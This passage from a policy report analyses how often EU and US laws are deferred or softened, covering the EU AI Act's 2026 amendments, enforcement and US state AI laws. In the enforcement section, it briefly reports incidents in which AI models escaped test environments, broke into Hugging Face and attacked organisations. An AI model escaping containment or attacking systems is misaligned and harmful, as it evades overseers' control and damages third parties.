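| Securities depositories regulation (fines for late settlement) | July 2014 | September 2020 | February 2022 | 17 months | Yes |
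| PRIIPs (fact sheets for retail investors) | November 2014 | December 2016 | January 2018 | 12 months | No |
| Second Payment Services Directive (secure login) | November 2015 | September 2019 | September 2019 | None | No |
| Securities financing regulation (reports on lending of shares and bonds) | November 2015 | April 2020 | April 2020 | None | No |

Three of the six financial laws started late. The last two entries took legal effect on time but started late in practice. European supervisors gave the card industry until the end of 2020 to introduce secure login for online payments, and ESMA told national supervisors not to prioritise the first lending reports until July 2020. Both delays are forbearance, so they don't count as deferrals.

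The regulation on securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds, is the least clear case. Its text gave no calendar date for the fines. A 2018 implementing rule set the date as September 2020, and the Commission then moved it twice. Legislators also later made the mandatory buy-in, a planned duty to replace undelivered securities, a last resort.

### From counts to rates

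Dividing deferred laws by all laws gives a rate of 0% for the digital list, which can't be right. Sixteen punctual laws don't show that a seventeenth could never be late. A simple correction, which the mathematician Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century, estimates the rate from k events in n laws as

(k + 1) / (n + 2).

The formula comes from assuming that every rate between 0% and 100% is equally likely before seeing the data, then averaging those rates, weighted by how well each fits the data. This has the same effect as adding two imaginary laws to the list, one deferred and one on time. The correction matters a lot for short lists but little for long ones. With 200 deferrals among 1,000 laws, it changes the estimate from 20% to 20.06%.

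For the digital list, k is 0 and n is 16, so the estimate is 1/18, or 5.6%. The 90% interval leaves a 5% chance that the true rate is below it and a 5% chance that it is above it. When k is 0, the chance that the true rate is higher than p is (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹, which here is (1 − p)¹⁷. Setting this to 0.05 gives an upper end of 1 − 0.05^(1/17), or 16%, and setting it to 0.95 gives a lower end of 0.3%. For other values of k, the ends come from the beta distribution, which most spreadsheets include.

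| Outcome | Events and laws | Estimated rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital laws: main duties deferred | 0 of 16 | 6% | 0.3% to 16% |
| Financial laws: main duties deferred | 3 of 6 | 50% | 23% to 77% |
| Digital laws: softened within five years of start | 0 of 5 | 14% | 1% to 39% |
| Financial laws: softened within five years of start | 3 of 6 | 50% | 23% to 77% |

DORA and MiCA are financial laws as well as digital ones. Moving them to the financial list would lower that list's deferral rate to 40% and leave the digital rate at 6%. The Cybersecurity Act and the Chips Act took effect within ten weeks of adoption and put few duties on firms, so there was little time or reason to postpone them. Dropping them would also leave the digital rate at about 6%.

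Counting late national laws changes the rate far more. As with NIS2, the Commission opened cases against most of the 27 member states for late or incomplete national laws, including 24 under the Electronic Communications Code and 23 under the Copyright Directive. If a directive counts as late when most countries miss its deadline, 3 of the 16 digital laws were late, and the rate rises from 6% to 22% (8% to 40%). All three directives on the list that have reached their deadline were late by this measure, compared with none of the 13 regulations. A firm should therefore check whether it faces a directive or a regulation before using the 6% rate.

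Softening is harder to estimate because only five of the digital laws have been in application for five years. The other 13 can still be used, since each has gone some time without being softened. Adding up the time from each law's enactment until five years after its start, or until December 2026 if that came first, gives about 77 law-years with no softening. Adding one event to the count of zero, as in the formula above, gives a hazard of about 1.3% a year. Over seven years, roughly the time from enactment to five years after the start, the chance of softening would be about 9%. The hazard could be as high as 3.9% a year, which would raise that chance to 24%.

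### Do digital laws start on time more often?

Comparing digital laws with other fields requires two more lists, built by similar rules. The first contains EU regulations from 2014 to 2024 on the safety of vehicles, devices and protective equipment. It excludes the General Product Safety Regulation, which is already on the digital list. The regulations on cable cars, protective equipment, gas appliances, vehicle approval and vehicle safety all started on time. The regulation on medical devices started late. The regulation on diagnostic tests kept its general start date, but legislators postponed the deadline for most existing tests, so it also counts as a deferral.

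The other list contains laws that make companies report on sustainability or check their suppliers for harm. Four started on time: the 2014 directive on non-financial reporting, the 2017 regulation on conflict minerals, and the rules on sustainable finance disclosure and on green investment labels. Legislators deferred the other three, which cover company sustainability reports, deforestation and batteries. The list excludes the newer supply chain directive because its original start date, July 2027, has not yet arrived.

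| List | Deferred | Estimated rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 0 of 16 | 6% | 0.3% to 16% |
| Financial | 3 of 6 | 50% | 23% to 77% |
| Product safety | 2 of 7 | 33% | 11% to 60% |
| Sustainability | 3 of 7 | 44% | 19% to 71% |

Together the three other lists have 8 deferrals among 20 laws. If the field made no difference, the chance that all 8 would fall outside the 16 digital laws would be about 0.4% by Fisher's exact test. The gap is therefore probably real, although the test assumes that the cases are independent, which they aren't. The evidence is weaker when each list is compared separately with the digital laws, with a chance of 1.3% for financial laws, 2.0% for sustainability laws and 8.3% for product safety laws.

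A likely explanation is that most of the digital laws require firms to change their own policies, contracts and websites. A platform can write a complaints procedure without waiting for anyone else, but MiFID II needed a central database, medical devices needed certification bodies, and the deforestation rules needed a working EU computer system. If this is the reason, then 6% is the wrong starting point for a digital law that depends on technical standards or outside inspectors. The Cyber Resilience Act is the clearest example of such a law on the list, and it hasn't reached its main start date.

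The eight delays range from 12 months to at least three years, with a median of about 20 months if repeated deferrals of the same duties are added together. The deforestation rules could be delayed further, since they are currently due to apply from 30 December 2026.

### What happens after a first deferral

Once a law has been deferred, another deferral is considerably more likely. Excluding AI laws and the rules that new American administrations froze, these lists and the histories of MiFID, train control, accounting and the other laws include 29 laws and standards that were formally deferred. Fourteen of them were formally deferred again at least once.

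| Group | Deferred at least once | Deferred again | Estimated rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU laws | 12 | 6 | 50% | 29% to 71% |
| US laws and agency rules | 6 | 4 | 63% | 34% to 87% |
| Accounting standards | 11 | 4 | 38% | 18% to 61% |
| All | 29 | 14 | 48% | 34% to 63% |

The six EU laws are those on medical devices, diagnostic tests, deforestation, supply chains, late settlement and PRIIPs, under which investment funds got extra years to comply. The four American ones are the Sarbanes-Oxley requirement on internal controls, REAL ID, the early swaps provisions and California's privacy rules for staff data. The accounting standards are IFRS 9 and the US standards on revenue, leases and insurance. Many of the second deferrals applied to only some of the firms covered.

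Selection bias affects this table too, since REAL ID is well known because the government kept postponing it. But on the fixed lists alone, including those of accounting standards, 9 of 19 deferrals were followed by a second, close to the whole table's 48%. Recent cases bias the rate downward, because legislators deferred the rules on batteries and chemical labels only in 2025, which has left little time for a second deferral.

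The rate of second deferrals, about half, is higher than any of the rates for a first deferral except the financial one. One explanation is that the original problem often outlasts the extra time. The other is that laws deferred once tend to be those that were difficult from the start, so the first deferral may not have caused the second. The forecast is the same under either explanation, but the difference matters a great deal to a legislator deciding whether to grant the first extension.

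### The wave since 2025

Since February 2025, the European Commission has presented twelve packages of amendments meant to simplify EU law, known as omnibuses, according to the Council of the EU. All aim to cut administrative costs by at least 25% for all firms and 35% for small and medium-sized ones. The omnibuses have delayed several other rules besides the sustainability directives. Battery makers' duty to check their supply chains moved from August 2025 to August 2027, and new labelling rules for chemicals moved to January 2028, according to the Council's *Timeline*.

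Dividing the 36 laws on the four lists by their original start date gives a rough comparison.

| Original start date | Deferred | Estimated rate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 6 of 30 | 22% | 11% to 35% |
| 2025 or later | 2 of 6 | 38% | 13% to 66% |

The rate seems to have risen, but the later group's six laws are too few to be sure. The two groups also contain different mixes of laws. Both of the deferred laws in the later group concern sustainability, while its four digital laws (DORA, the Media Freedom Act, the Data Act and the Political Advertising Regulation) all started on time in 2025, in the middle of the wave. The deforestation regulation falls in the earlier group by two days. Moving it to the later group would change the rates to 19% for the earlier group and 44% for the later one.

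These cases are not independent, because they have a common cause. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus simplification legislative packages* (2026) traces the packages to repeated calls from national leaders since October 2024, following two reports on Europe's competitiveness. The same institutions handle the packages, and the Council set up a working group for them. A change in the political mood could have stopped several deferrals at once, so three of these deferrals give a forecaster much less evidence than three from different decades.

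A formula from survey research estimates how much information correlated cases provide. If m cases from one group have a correlation of r, they provide about as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1) × r) independent cases. With a correlation of 0.5, the six later laws would provide about as much information as 6 / 3.5, or 1.7, independent laws. Nobody has measured the correlation, so 0.5 is only an illustration, but the interval of 13% to 66% is certainly too narrow.

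The estimated rate of softening has the same problem, because a single vote on the Digital Omnibus could nearly triple it. The proposal's full title, in a document from the Council of the EU, lists four digital laws for repeal, including the Data Governance Act. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* explains that the proposal would group data rules into two main laws, so part of the repealed laws' content would survive. But the package would also make registration voluntary for many data brokers now under the Data Governance Act and narrow governments' right to demand company data under the Data Act. If legislators adopted both changes, the estimated chance that a digital law is softened over seven years would rise from 9% to about 24%.

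One package in this wave failed. It would have suspended certain duties on producers to appoint a representative for waste rules in other EU countries. Member states opposed it, partly because a broader recycling law was on its way, and the Council dropped the package in April 2026. Adding this failure and the successful proposals on batteries and chemicals to the nine earlier EU postponement proposals gives 11 successes out of 12, which lowers the estimated success rate from 91% to 86%.

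In *A Dataset of EU Legal and Policy Instruments for the Digital World* (2025), Zenner, Marcus and Sekut complained that the Commission ignored its own procedure for preparing laws when it wrote the first omnibus, and that large parts of the omnibus were unconvincing as a result. Skipping that procedure makes amendments quicker to propose, which may be one reason the wave has reached so many laws.

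For a law due in 2027, the long-run rate is probably too low. In March 2026 national leaders asked for agreement on all pending packages by the end of the year and invited the Commission to propose more. A forecaster could, for example, give the wave a 70% chance of continuing and weight the two rates in the table above accordingly, which gives 0.7 × 38% + 0.3 × 22%, or 33%. A forecaster who is wrong about one law will probably be wrong about others, because several start dates may move together if the wave continues and most may hold if it ends.

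### Single duties and famous cases

Counting duties instead of laws can raise or lower the rate. Suppose MiFID II contains 100 duties and each of the other five financial laws contains 20. Legislators postponed all the duties in MiFID II and PRIIPs, and perhaps half of those in the depositories regulation. That makes 130 of 200 duties, or 65%, compared with 3 of 6 laws, mainly because MiFID II is so long. Counting duties lowers the rate when legislators postpone only one part of a law. The Battery Regulation also covers safety, labels, recycling and much else, so most of its duties were not part of the 2025 deferral.

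For the digital laws, counting duties instead of laws mainly creates false confidence, because legislators often move duties in blocks. If each of the 16 laws contained 20 duties and none moved, the formula would give 1 / (320 + 2), or 0.3%, but the evidence would still come from only 16 laws. About 6% is therefore the more sensible estimate of the chance that a law's main duties move. The chance for one particular duty should be somewhat lower, but higher if it needs a standard or database that isn't ready.

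Adding famous cases distorts the result more. Someone writing about delayed technology rules might reasonably add MiFID II and the rules on medical devices, deforestation, sustainability reporting and wireless device security to the digital list. All five were deferred, and all involve technology or data in some way. Adding them would raise the count to 5 of 21 and the estimated rate from 6% to 26%, even though no digital law on the original list was deferred.

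## The EU AI Act: which deadlines moved and which held

EU legislators postponed the largest group of duties in the AI Act in July 2026, publishing the change nine days before the first of those duties were due to start. Most of the Act's other dates held.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI, such as scoring people on their social behaviour, and puts its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, which fall into two groups. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan. Annex I lists EU product safety laws, such as those on medical devices and toys, and covers AI that keeps these products safe. Makers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their training data, keep records and make sure a person can step in. Lighter rules require companies to tell people when they are dealing with AI. A separate chapter covers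 general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

### The old and new dates

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed some of the dates set in 2024 and left the rest alone.

| Duty | Date set in 2024 | Date since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans; staff knowledge of AI | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| General-purpose models, new releases | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
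| Member states name authorities and set penalties | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Telling people about chatbots and deepfakes | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, new systems | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| The same marks, systems already on sale | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
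| National test environments for new AI systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems, Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems, Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| General-purpose models released before August 2025 | 2 August 2027 | Unchanged |
| Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities | 2 August 2030 | Unchanged |
| Ban on AI-made sexual images without consent and child abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

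Four of the twelve original dates moved, by 4 to 16 months. That count understates the deferral, because the deferred high-risk rules account for most of the work the Act requires of most regulated companies. The AI Act counts as deferred under the test used for the fixed list of digital laws.

The Commission also got more time to issue a template for the plans that companies use to monitor high-risk systems after sale. The deadline moved from February 2026 to September 2027, and the template will be voluntary rather than binding.

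### Late standards and missing authorities

The high-risk rules mostly set goals. For example, they require a system to be accurate enough for its purpose, but leave harmonised standards to describe how to measure and document that. In May 2023 the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards on ten topics, from risk management to cybersecurity, by April 2025. Legislators were still negotiating the Act, so CEN and CENELEC started from a text that kept changing for another year. They missed the April deadline and then a second one in August 2025.

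The first standard, on quality management, gained legal recognition in October 2026 (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026), eighteen months after the original deadline for the whole set. The process has been criticized as slow, and the European Ombudsman, who handles complaints about EU institutions, has also urged more openness in how the standards are written (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

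Companies can comply without a standard, but some of them will pay more to do so. Makers of facial recognition and other biometric systems, for instance, may check their own products only if they follow harmonised standards. Otherwise, an outside body must certify the products.

Governments were late too. Each member state had to name its AI authorities by 2 August 2025 and choose one as a single point of contact. By March 2026, only 8 of the 27 had told the Commission which authority they had chosen, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Some of the other 19 may have had working authorities they had not yet reported, but companies there could easily have been unsure whom to ask.

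The European Parliament and Council cited both problems as reasons for the delay. They noted that the fallbacks were also late, including the technical specifications the Commission may write itself when standards are unavailable.

The Act also requires companies to register Annex III systems in a public EU database before selling them. The rules that decide which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so the database will probably stay nearly empty until then. The deferral gives the Commission more time to get the database working, and the delays to Eudamed, the EU's medical device database, suggest the Commission may need it.

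### From "no pause" to a new date

Calls to pause the Act became prominent in mid-2025. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, asked for a pause in June. In early July the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, called for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. A Commission spokesman ruled it out the next day. The duties on general-purpose models started on time that August. No standard for high-risk systems was ready by then, and the second deadline for producing the standards was about to pass.

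On 19 November 2025, four and a half months after refusing to delay the Act's deadlines, the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk duties as part of its Digital Omnibus. It had kept to its July refusal for general-purpose models but not for high-risk systems.

The Commission proposed tying the start of the duties to its own decision that standards or other guidance were available. Annex III duties would start six months after that decision, and Annex I duties twelve months after it. Even without a decision, the duties would start by 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for Annex I. If the Commission had made its decision on 1 March 2027, for example, Annex III duties would have started on 1 September 2027, three months before the final date.

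This condition was logical, since it tied the duty to what companies were waiting for. But nobody could put a date in a contract or a budget, and companies might get only six months' notice. The Commission would also have had to judge whether its own guidance was good enough, while lobbyists on both sides tried to influence the decision. In March 2026 both Parliament and the member states dropped the condition and turned the two backstops into fixed dates. The stated aim in the final text is legal certainty. Companies therefore got the latest dates in the Commission's plan, with no risk of an earlier start.

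With fixed dates, the duties will apply even if the standards are late again, unless lawmakers pass another amendment. Under the Commission's conditional plan, late standards would have delayed the duties automatically, but only until the backstop dates. Any delay beyond those would also have required an amendment.

Negotiators had hoped to finish in late April, but a dispute over Annex I products delayed them, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament wanted industrial products to be governed by their own safety laws rather than directly by the Act. The compromise made this change only for machinery. Parliament voted on 16 June, the Council decided on 29 June, and the presidents of the two institutions signed the regulation on 8 July. The Official Journal published it on 24 July, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

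The Council's decision came 222 days after the proposal, compared with a median of about eleven weeks for the nine earlier EU postponements. Of those nine, only the first MiFID's took longer. The extra time is to be expected when legislators reopen a law's content as well as its dates. The GDPR part of the Digital Omnibus, which had no such deadline, was still pending in December.

### What legislators cut and what they added

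The same regulation also softened the Act. These are the main reductions.

| Subject | 2024 text | After the amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies ensure a sufficient level, as far as they can | Companies take steps to support it, with no set level for any individual |
| AI in machinery | High-risk rules apply directly | Commission must write matching rules into machinery law by August 2028 |
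| Other Annex I products | All high-risk duties apply | Commission can limit duties where another product law protects people equally well |
| AI as a safety component | Broader definition | Leaves out AI used solely for things like convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger people |
| Quality management | Simpler version for the smallest firms | Simpler version for most small and medium-sized firms |
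| Technical documents and maximum fines | Easier terms for small and medium-sized firms | Same terms for firms with up to about 750 staff |
| Registering Annex III systems judged not to be high-risk | Nine pieces of information | Seven |

The change to the duty on staff knowledge is the clearest case of softening, because that duty had applied since February 2025. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) says that the regulation did not suspend or defer duties that already applied. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide on euaiact.com, is less careful in saying that nothing already in force was rolled back, since the dates held but the content of this duty was softened.

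Machinery is harder to classify because the outcome depends on the Commission. Machine makers will face similar duties under a different law if the Commission copies the requirements faithfully, but the move will have cut their duties if it writes weaker requirements or misses its date. The effect of the Commission's power to limit duties for other products is also uncertain. Legislators wrote that this power must not lower the overall level of protection, but the Commission has until August 2027 to say which duties it will limit.

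The registration change may matter more than it seems. A company can decide that its Annex III system isn't high-risk, for example because it performs only a narrow task. It must still register the system and name the exemption it relies on, but it no longer has to summarise its reasons publicly. Authorities can still ask for the full assessment, but journalists and rejected job applicants will find it harder to see whether the exemption was justified. Legislators softened the Act less than the Commission had proposed, which was to abolish this registration altogether.

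The final text also shortened one of the delays the Commission had proposed. It gave providers of existing systems until 2 December 2026, rather than February 2027, to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated content.

Some changes made the Act stricter. After users of the chatbot Grok made large numbers of sexualised images of real people around the start of 2026, Parliament and the member states added a ban that the European Commission had not proposed. It covers systems built to make such images or child abuse material, as well as systems that can foreseeably be used that way and lack reasonable safeguards. The Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists this as a ninth prohibited practice.

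The AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, also gained sole charge of most AI systems whose maker built the underlying model, and of AI inside the platforms and search engines that the Digital Services Act classes as very large. It can inspect offices and fine a company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to comply. This could avoid the backlog of cases that formed in Ireland under the GDPR, if the office has enough staff. Legislators told the Commission to give it adequate resources but did not set a figure.

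### The dispute over the delay

The case for the delay is that companies would have had to comply before the standards and authorities were in place. A company might have built its own compliance system in 2026 and then had to rebuild it when the standards arrived. It would also have had no authority to consult, and careful companies would have paid to meet duties that careless competitors could ignore. If the August 2026 deadline had held, the law might have taken effect with hardly anyone enforcing it.

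Opponents of the delay reply that it harms the people these systems affect. A job applicant rejected by a hiring program in early 2027 won't have the Act's protections, though discrimination and privacy law will still apply. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities expressed concern about the postponement and asked legislators to consider keeping the original date for some duties, such as transparency.

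A more technical objection is that the delay gives companies longer to bring high-risk systems to market under an exemption. The Act has always exempted systems already on the market before a cutoff date, unless their design changes significantly. That cutoff was 2 August 2026, but it now follows the new start dates, which gives companies sixteen more months for Annex III systems. For Annex I products, the cutoff moved by two years even though the duties for those products moved by only one, because the old cutoff fell a year before those duties were due to begin.

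According to the regulation's preamble, if a company lawfully sells one unit of a system before the cutoff, the exemption lets it keep selling units of the same type and model afterwards, without extra certification, as long as the design stays the same. A firm could therefore release a loan-scoring system in November 2027 and sell it for years without ever meeting the high-risk rules.

How serious this is depends on what counts as a significant change. Most AI software changes often, and a supplier that froze its product to stay exempt would fall behind competitors. But a regulator would have to notice a change and show that it was significant, and companies will have a strong incentive to call their updates minor. The exemption is narrower in the public sector, where older systems must comply by August 2030, and the bans apply to systems of any age. The critics seem right that the delay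 widened a gap, though the gap existed before the delay.

Others object that the amendment postpones the deadlines without providing standards or inspectors, and removes some of the pressure to provide them. This argument has some force, because only one standard had been recognised by October 2026, less than fourteen months before the Annex III duties start. To give companies a full year with the complete set, the standards bodies would have needed to deliver the rest by the start of December 2026. But extra time worked for the security rules on wireless devices, whose standards arrived during a one-year deferral.

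### Enforcement by December 2026

The duties on general-purpose models applied for a year before the Commission could punish anyone for breaking them. The 2024 text withheld that power until August 2026, so the gap was not leniency by the Commission. California's privacy law had a similar gap of up to six months. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the AI Office's approach during that year as very cooperative.

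The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, 22 days after it gained its enforcement powers. More than thirty companies received them, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some questions were about the safety of the most advanced models. Others were about copyright and transparency, especially for companies that had not published the required summary of their training data. The office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

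Two incidents that summer gave it an early test. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post.

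In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "the AI Act is fully enforced" and that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). His claim of full enforcement was an overstatement, since the high-risk duties were still more than a year away. In October, the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests about the incidents because it considered that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

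National authorities enforce most of the rest. They have been able to punish banned practices since August 2025, at least in countries that have appointed them and set penalties. It is unclear how many cases they have opened. So far they have had no high-risk duties to enforce, and the new ban and the marking duty for older systems have applied only since 2 December.

The AI Office had not opened formal proceedings against OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December. Bloomberg had reported two days earlier that the office might open them that month or in January, but the Commission said it had "only sent requests for information" and was studying the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

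Any case would face an early dispute over whether the Act applies. The Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers doubt that it covers them. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the courts rejected that reading, a company could defeat the case without showing that its safety measures were adequate.

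## AI laws in US states and South Korea

In May 2024, Colorado passed the US law most similar to the EU's rules for high-risk AI. Legislators delayed it by five months, then replaced it with a narrower law before anyone had enforced it. Most of the other main state AI laws took effect on the date set in their text, as did South Korea's national AI act.

### How Colorado's first law came apart

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI systems that play a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Its duties for developers, which build the systems, and deployers, which use them, were due to start on 1 February 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed it "with reservations" and urged legislators to "significantly improve" it before it took effect, according to Pluribus News' *Colo. Gov signs AI regulation bill*. Less than a month later, Polis, Attorney General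 Phil Weiser and the act's main sponsor, Senator Robert Rodriguez, publicly promised to revise it and said they were open to a delay.

Revising Colorado's AI Act took two years. Attempts to amend it failed in the regular session of 2025 (DCI Consulting, *Colorado Moves to Overhaul its AI Act*). Legislators tried again in a special session that August, but negotiators could not agree on how developers and deployers should share liability. Legislators therefore changed only the start date, moving it to 30 June 2026 to allow time for revisions (StateScoop). In March 2026 Governor Polis released a framework that replaced bias audits and risk plans with notices to the people affected.

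On 9 April xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the act, arguing that it forced developers to build the state's views on diversity into their products. The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on 24 April, objecting that the act required companies to prevent unintentional disparities between groups but exempted discrimination meant to increase diversity. Weiser, xAI and the department together asked for a pause because legislators might soon change the law. On 27 April a magistrate judge barred enforcement until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026).

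Legislators took up the replacement, SB 26-189, on 1 May and passed it on 12 May, and Polis signed it two days later (Digital Policy Alert (2026)). The lawsuit probably wasn't the main reason for the replacement, though it may have added urgency. Polis had wanted changes since 2024, and his framework came out before xAI sued. Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive".

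### What the replacement kept

The texts of Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) and Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) differ as follows.

| Duty | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Take reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Run a risk management programme | Deployers | Dropped |
| Assess each system's impact | Deployers, every year and after major changes | Dropped |
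| Review systems yearly for discrimination | Deployers | Dropped |
| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days | Dropped |
| Publish a statement on high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | Dropped |
| Tell people they are dealing with AI | Any system meant to interact with consumers | Dropped, though a separate 2026 law covers chatbots |
| Give deployers technical information | Includes how the developer tested for bias | Shorter list, without bias testing |
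| Notify people before a decision | Notice to each person | A prominent public notice is enough |
| Explain an unfavourable decision | Main reasons, the system's role, and the data used | The system's role within 30 days, with details of the data on request |
| Let people correct their data | Yes | Yes, but not scores or opinions |
| Let people appeal | Human review if technically feasible | Human review if commercially reasonable |
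| Keep records for three years | Deployers' impact assessments | Compliance records of developers and deployers |

Seven of the thirteen duties were removed, including every one that required companies to look for discrimination themselves. A rejected applicant can still learn that a system played a part in the decision and ask a person to review it, but the employer no longer has to check whether the system rejects one group more often than another. Discrimination remains illegal under older laws.

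A few changes made the law stricter. The new act drops the 2024 act's exemption from some duties for deployers with fewer than 50 staff. It also defines human review more tightly, requiring the reviewer to have training, look at the underlying evidence and not simply accept the system's output. In most cases, it voids contract terms that shift liability for discrimination between developers and deployers.

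The new act replaces the 2024 act only from 1 January 2027, so on a literal reading the 2024 duties apply from 30 June 2026 until the end of the year. Only the attorney general could enforce them, and Weiser had confirmed that he would not do so that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls the 2024 act "never implemented", which is accurate in practice. Colorado deferred the act by five months and then practised forbearance. The duties kept in the new act will start eleven months after the original date.

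### Will the new date hold?

The 1 January date still stood on 20 November 2026, when Zweifel-Keegan described it as the date when compliance begins for automated decisions in both Colorado and California. The attorney general must also adopt detailed rules by 1 January. His office published a draft on 11 August and a revised draft on 6 October, and held a hearing on 26 October.

Business groups asked for more time at the hearing. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months after the final rules. The attorney general's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw objected that this promise wasn't binding and gave companies nothing definite to plan around. EPIC, a privacy group,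 and two other organisations asked for stronger rules instead.

The act applies only where a system's output materially influences a decision, and a dispute over that test could decide how many systems the act covers. The October draft presumes material influence if the decision-maker looked at the output and the decision matched it, though the company can show otherwise. Crenshaw argued that this would include cases where the reviewer independently reached the same conclusion. But without some presumption, companies could use a token human reviewer to avoid coverage, as critics fear will happen under California's privacy rules on automated decisions.

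The act does not make its January start conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules, although the law firm Davis Polk (2026) says it does. A court could still delay the start because xAI's case is not over (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). That seems less likely than it did in April, because the new act omits the duty to prevent discrimination and the exemption for diversity, which xAI and the Justice Department both attacked.

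Enforcement will probably be light at first. Legislators gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the first year, assuming it would need 40% of one extra full-time post. Until 2030, companies also get 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general can sue, unless the violation can't be fixed or was deliberate or repeated. The act requires the attorney general to tell legislators in January 2028 and January 2029 how many cases the office brought and how many companies it allowed to fix a violation instead of suing them, figures that few regulators publish.

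### Frontier models, labels and chatbots

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most advanced AI models. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and issue a report with each new model. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and it took effect on schedule on 1 January 2026. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill a year earlier, so the biggest cuts came before enactment. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law, which OpenAI denied. The state's attorney general, who can seek up to $1 million per violation, doesn't seem to have announced a penalty.

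New York's RAISE Act covers similar companies and requires them to report safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it the following year. The amendment moved the effective date from March 2026 to 1 January 2027, cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and removed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It also created an office to oversee developers. The amendment formally delayed and weakened an enacted law, but Hochul would not have signed the act without those changes, so the amended version could reasonably be treated as the original law.

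California's AI transparency law, SB 942, requires the makers of popular image, video and audio generators to mark their output and offer a free tool for detecting it. Legislators enacted it in September 2024 with a start date of January 2026, then postponed it to 2 August 2026, when similar EU duties were due to begin. AI Law Tracker, a compliance website, still listed the August date in July. The amendment that postponed the law also strengthened it by adding duties for large online platforms from 2027 and camera makers from 2028.

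Texas, unlike Colorado, narrowed its AI law before passing it. An early bill also required risk programmes and impact assessments, but the act passed in June 2025 dropped most of those requirements and mainly bans harmful uses of AI, such as encouraging suicide or deliberately discriminating. It took effect on schedule in January 2026. Illinois's 2024 amendment to its civil rights law also took effect on schedule that month. It bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate, even unintentionally, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring.

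Utah's 2024 AI act took effect less than two months after the governor signed it. It required companies to disclose that they were using a chatbot if a customer asked, and required licensed professionals such as doctors to disclose it without being asked. In 2025 legislators limited the professionals' duty to high-risk conversations, such as those involving medical advice. They also added protections for users of mental health chatbots and postponed the act's expiry from 2025 to 2027.

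### New York City's hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 is the oldest of these laws, and its enforcement is the best documented. Employers that use automated tools to screen candidates must get an independent bias audit of the tools every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The law took effect on 1 January 2023, but the city's consumer protection department was still writing the rules. It postponed enforcement to April, and then to 5 July.

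The final rules cover fewer tools than many people had expected. An employer has to comply only if it relies on the tool's score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or lets the score override other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors is exempt.

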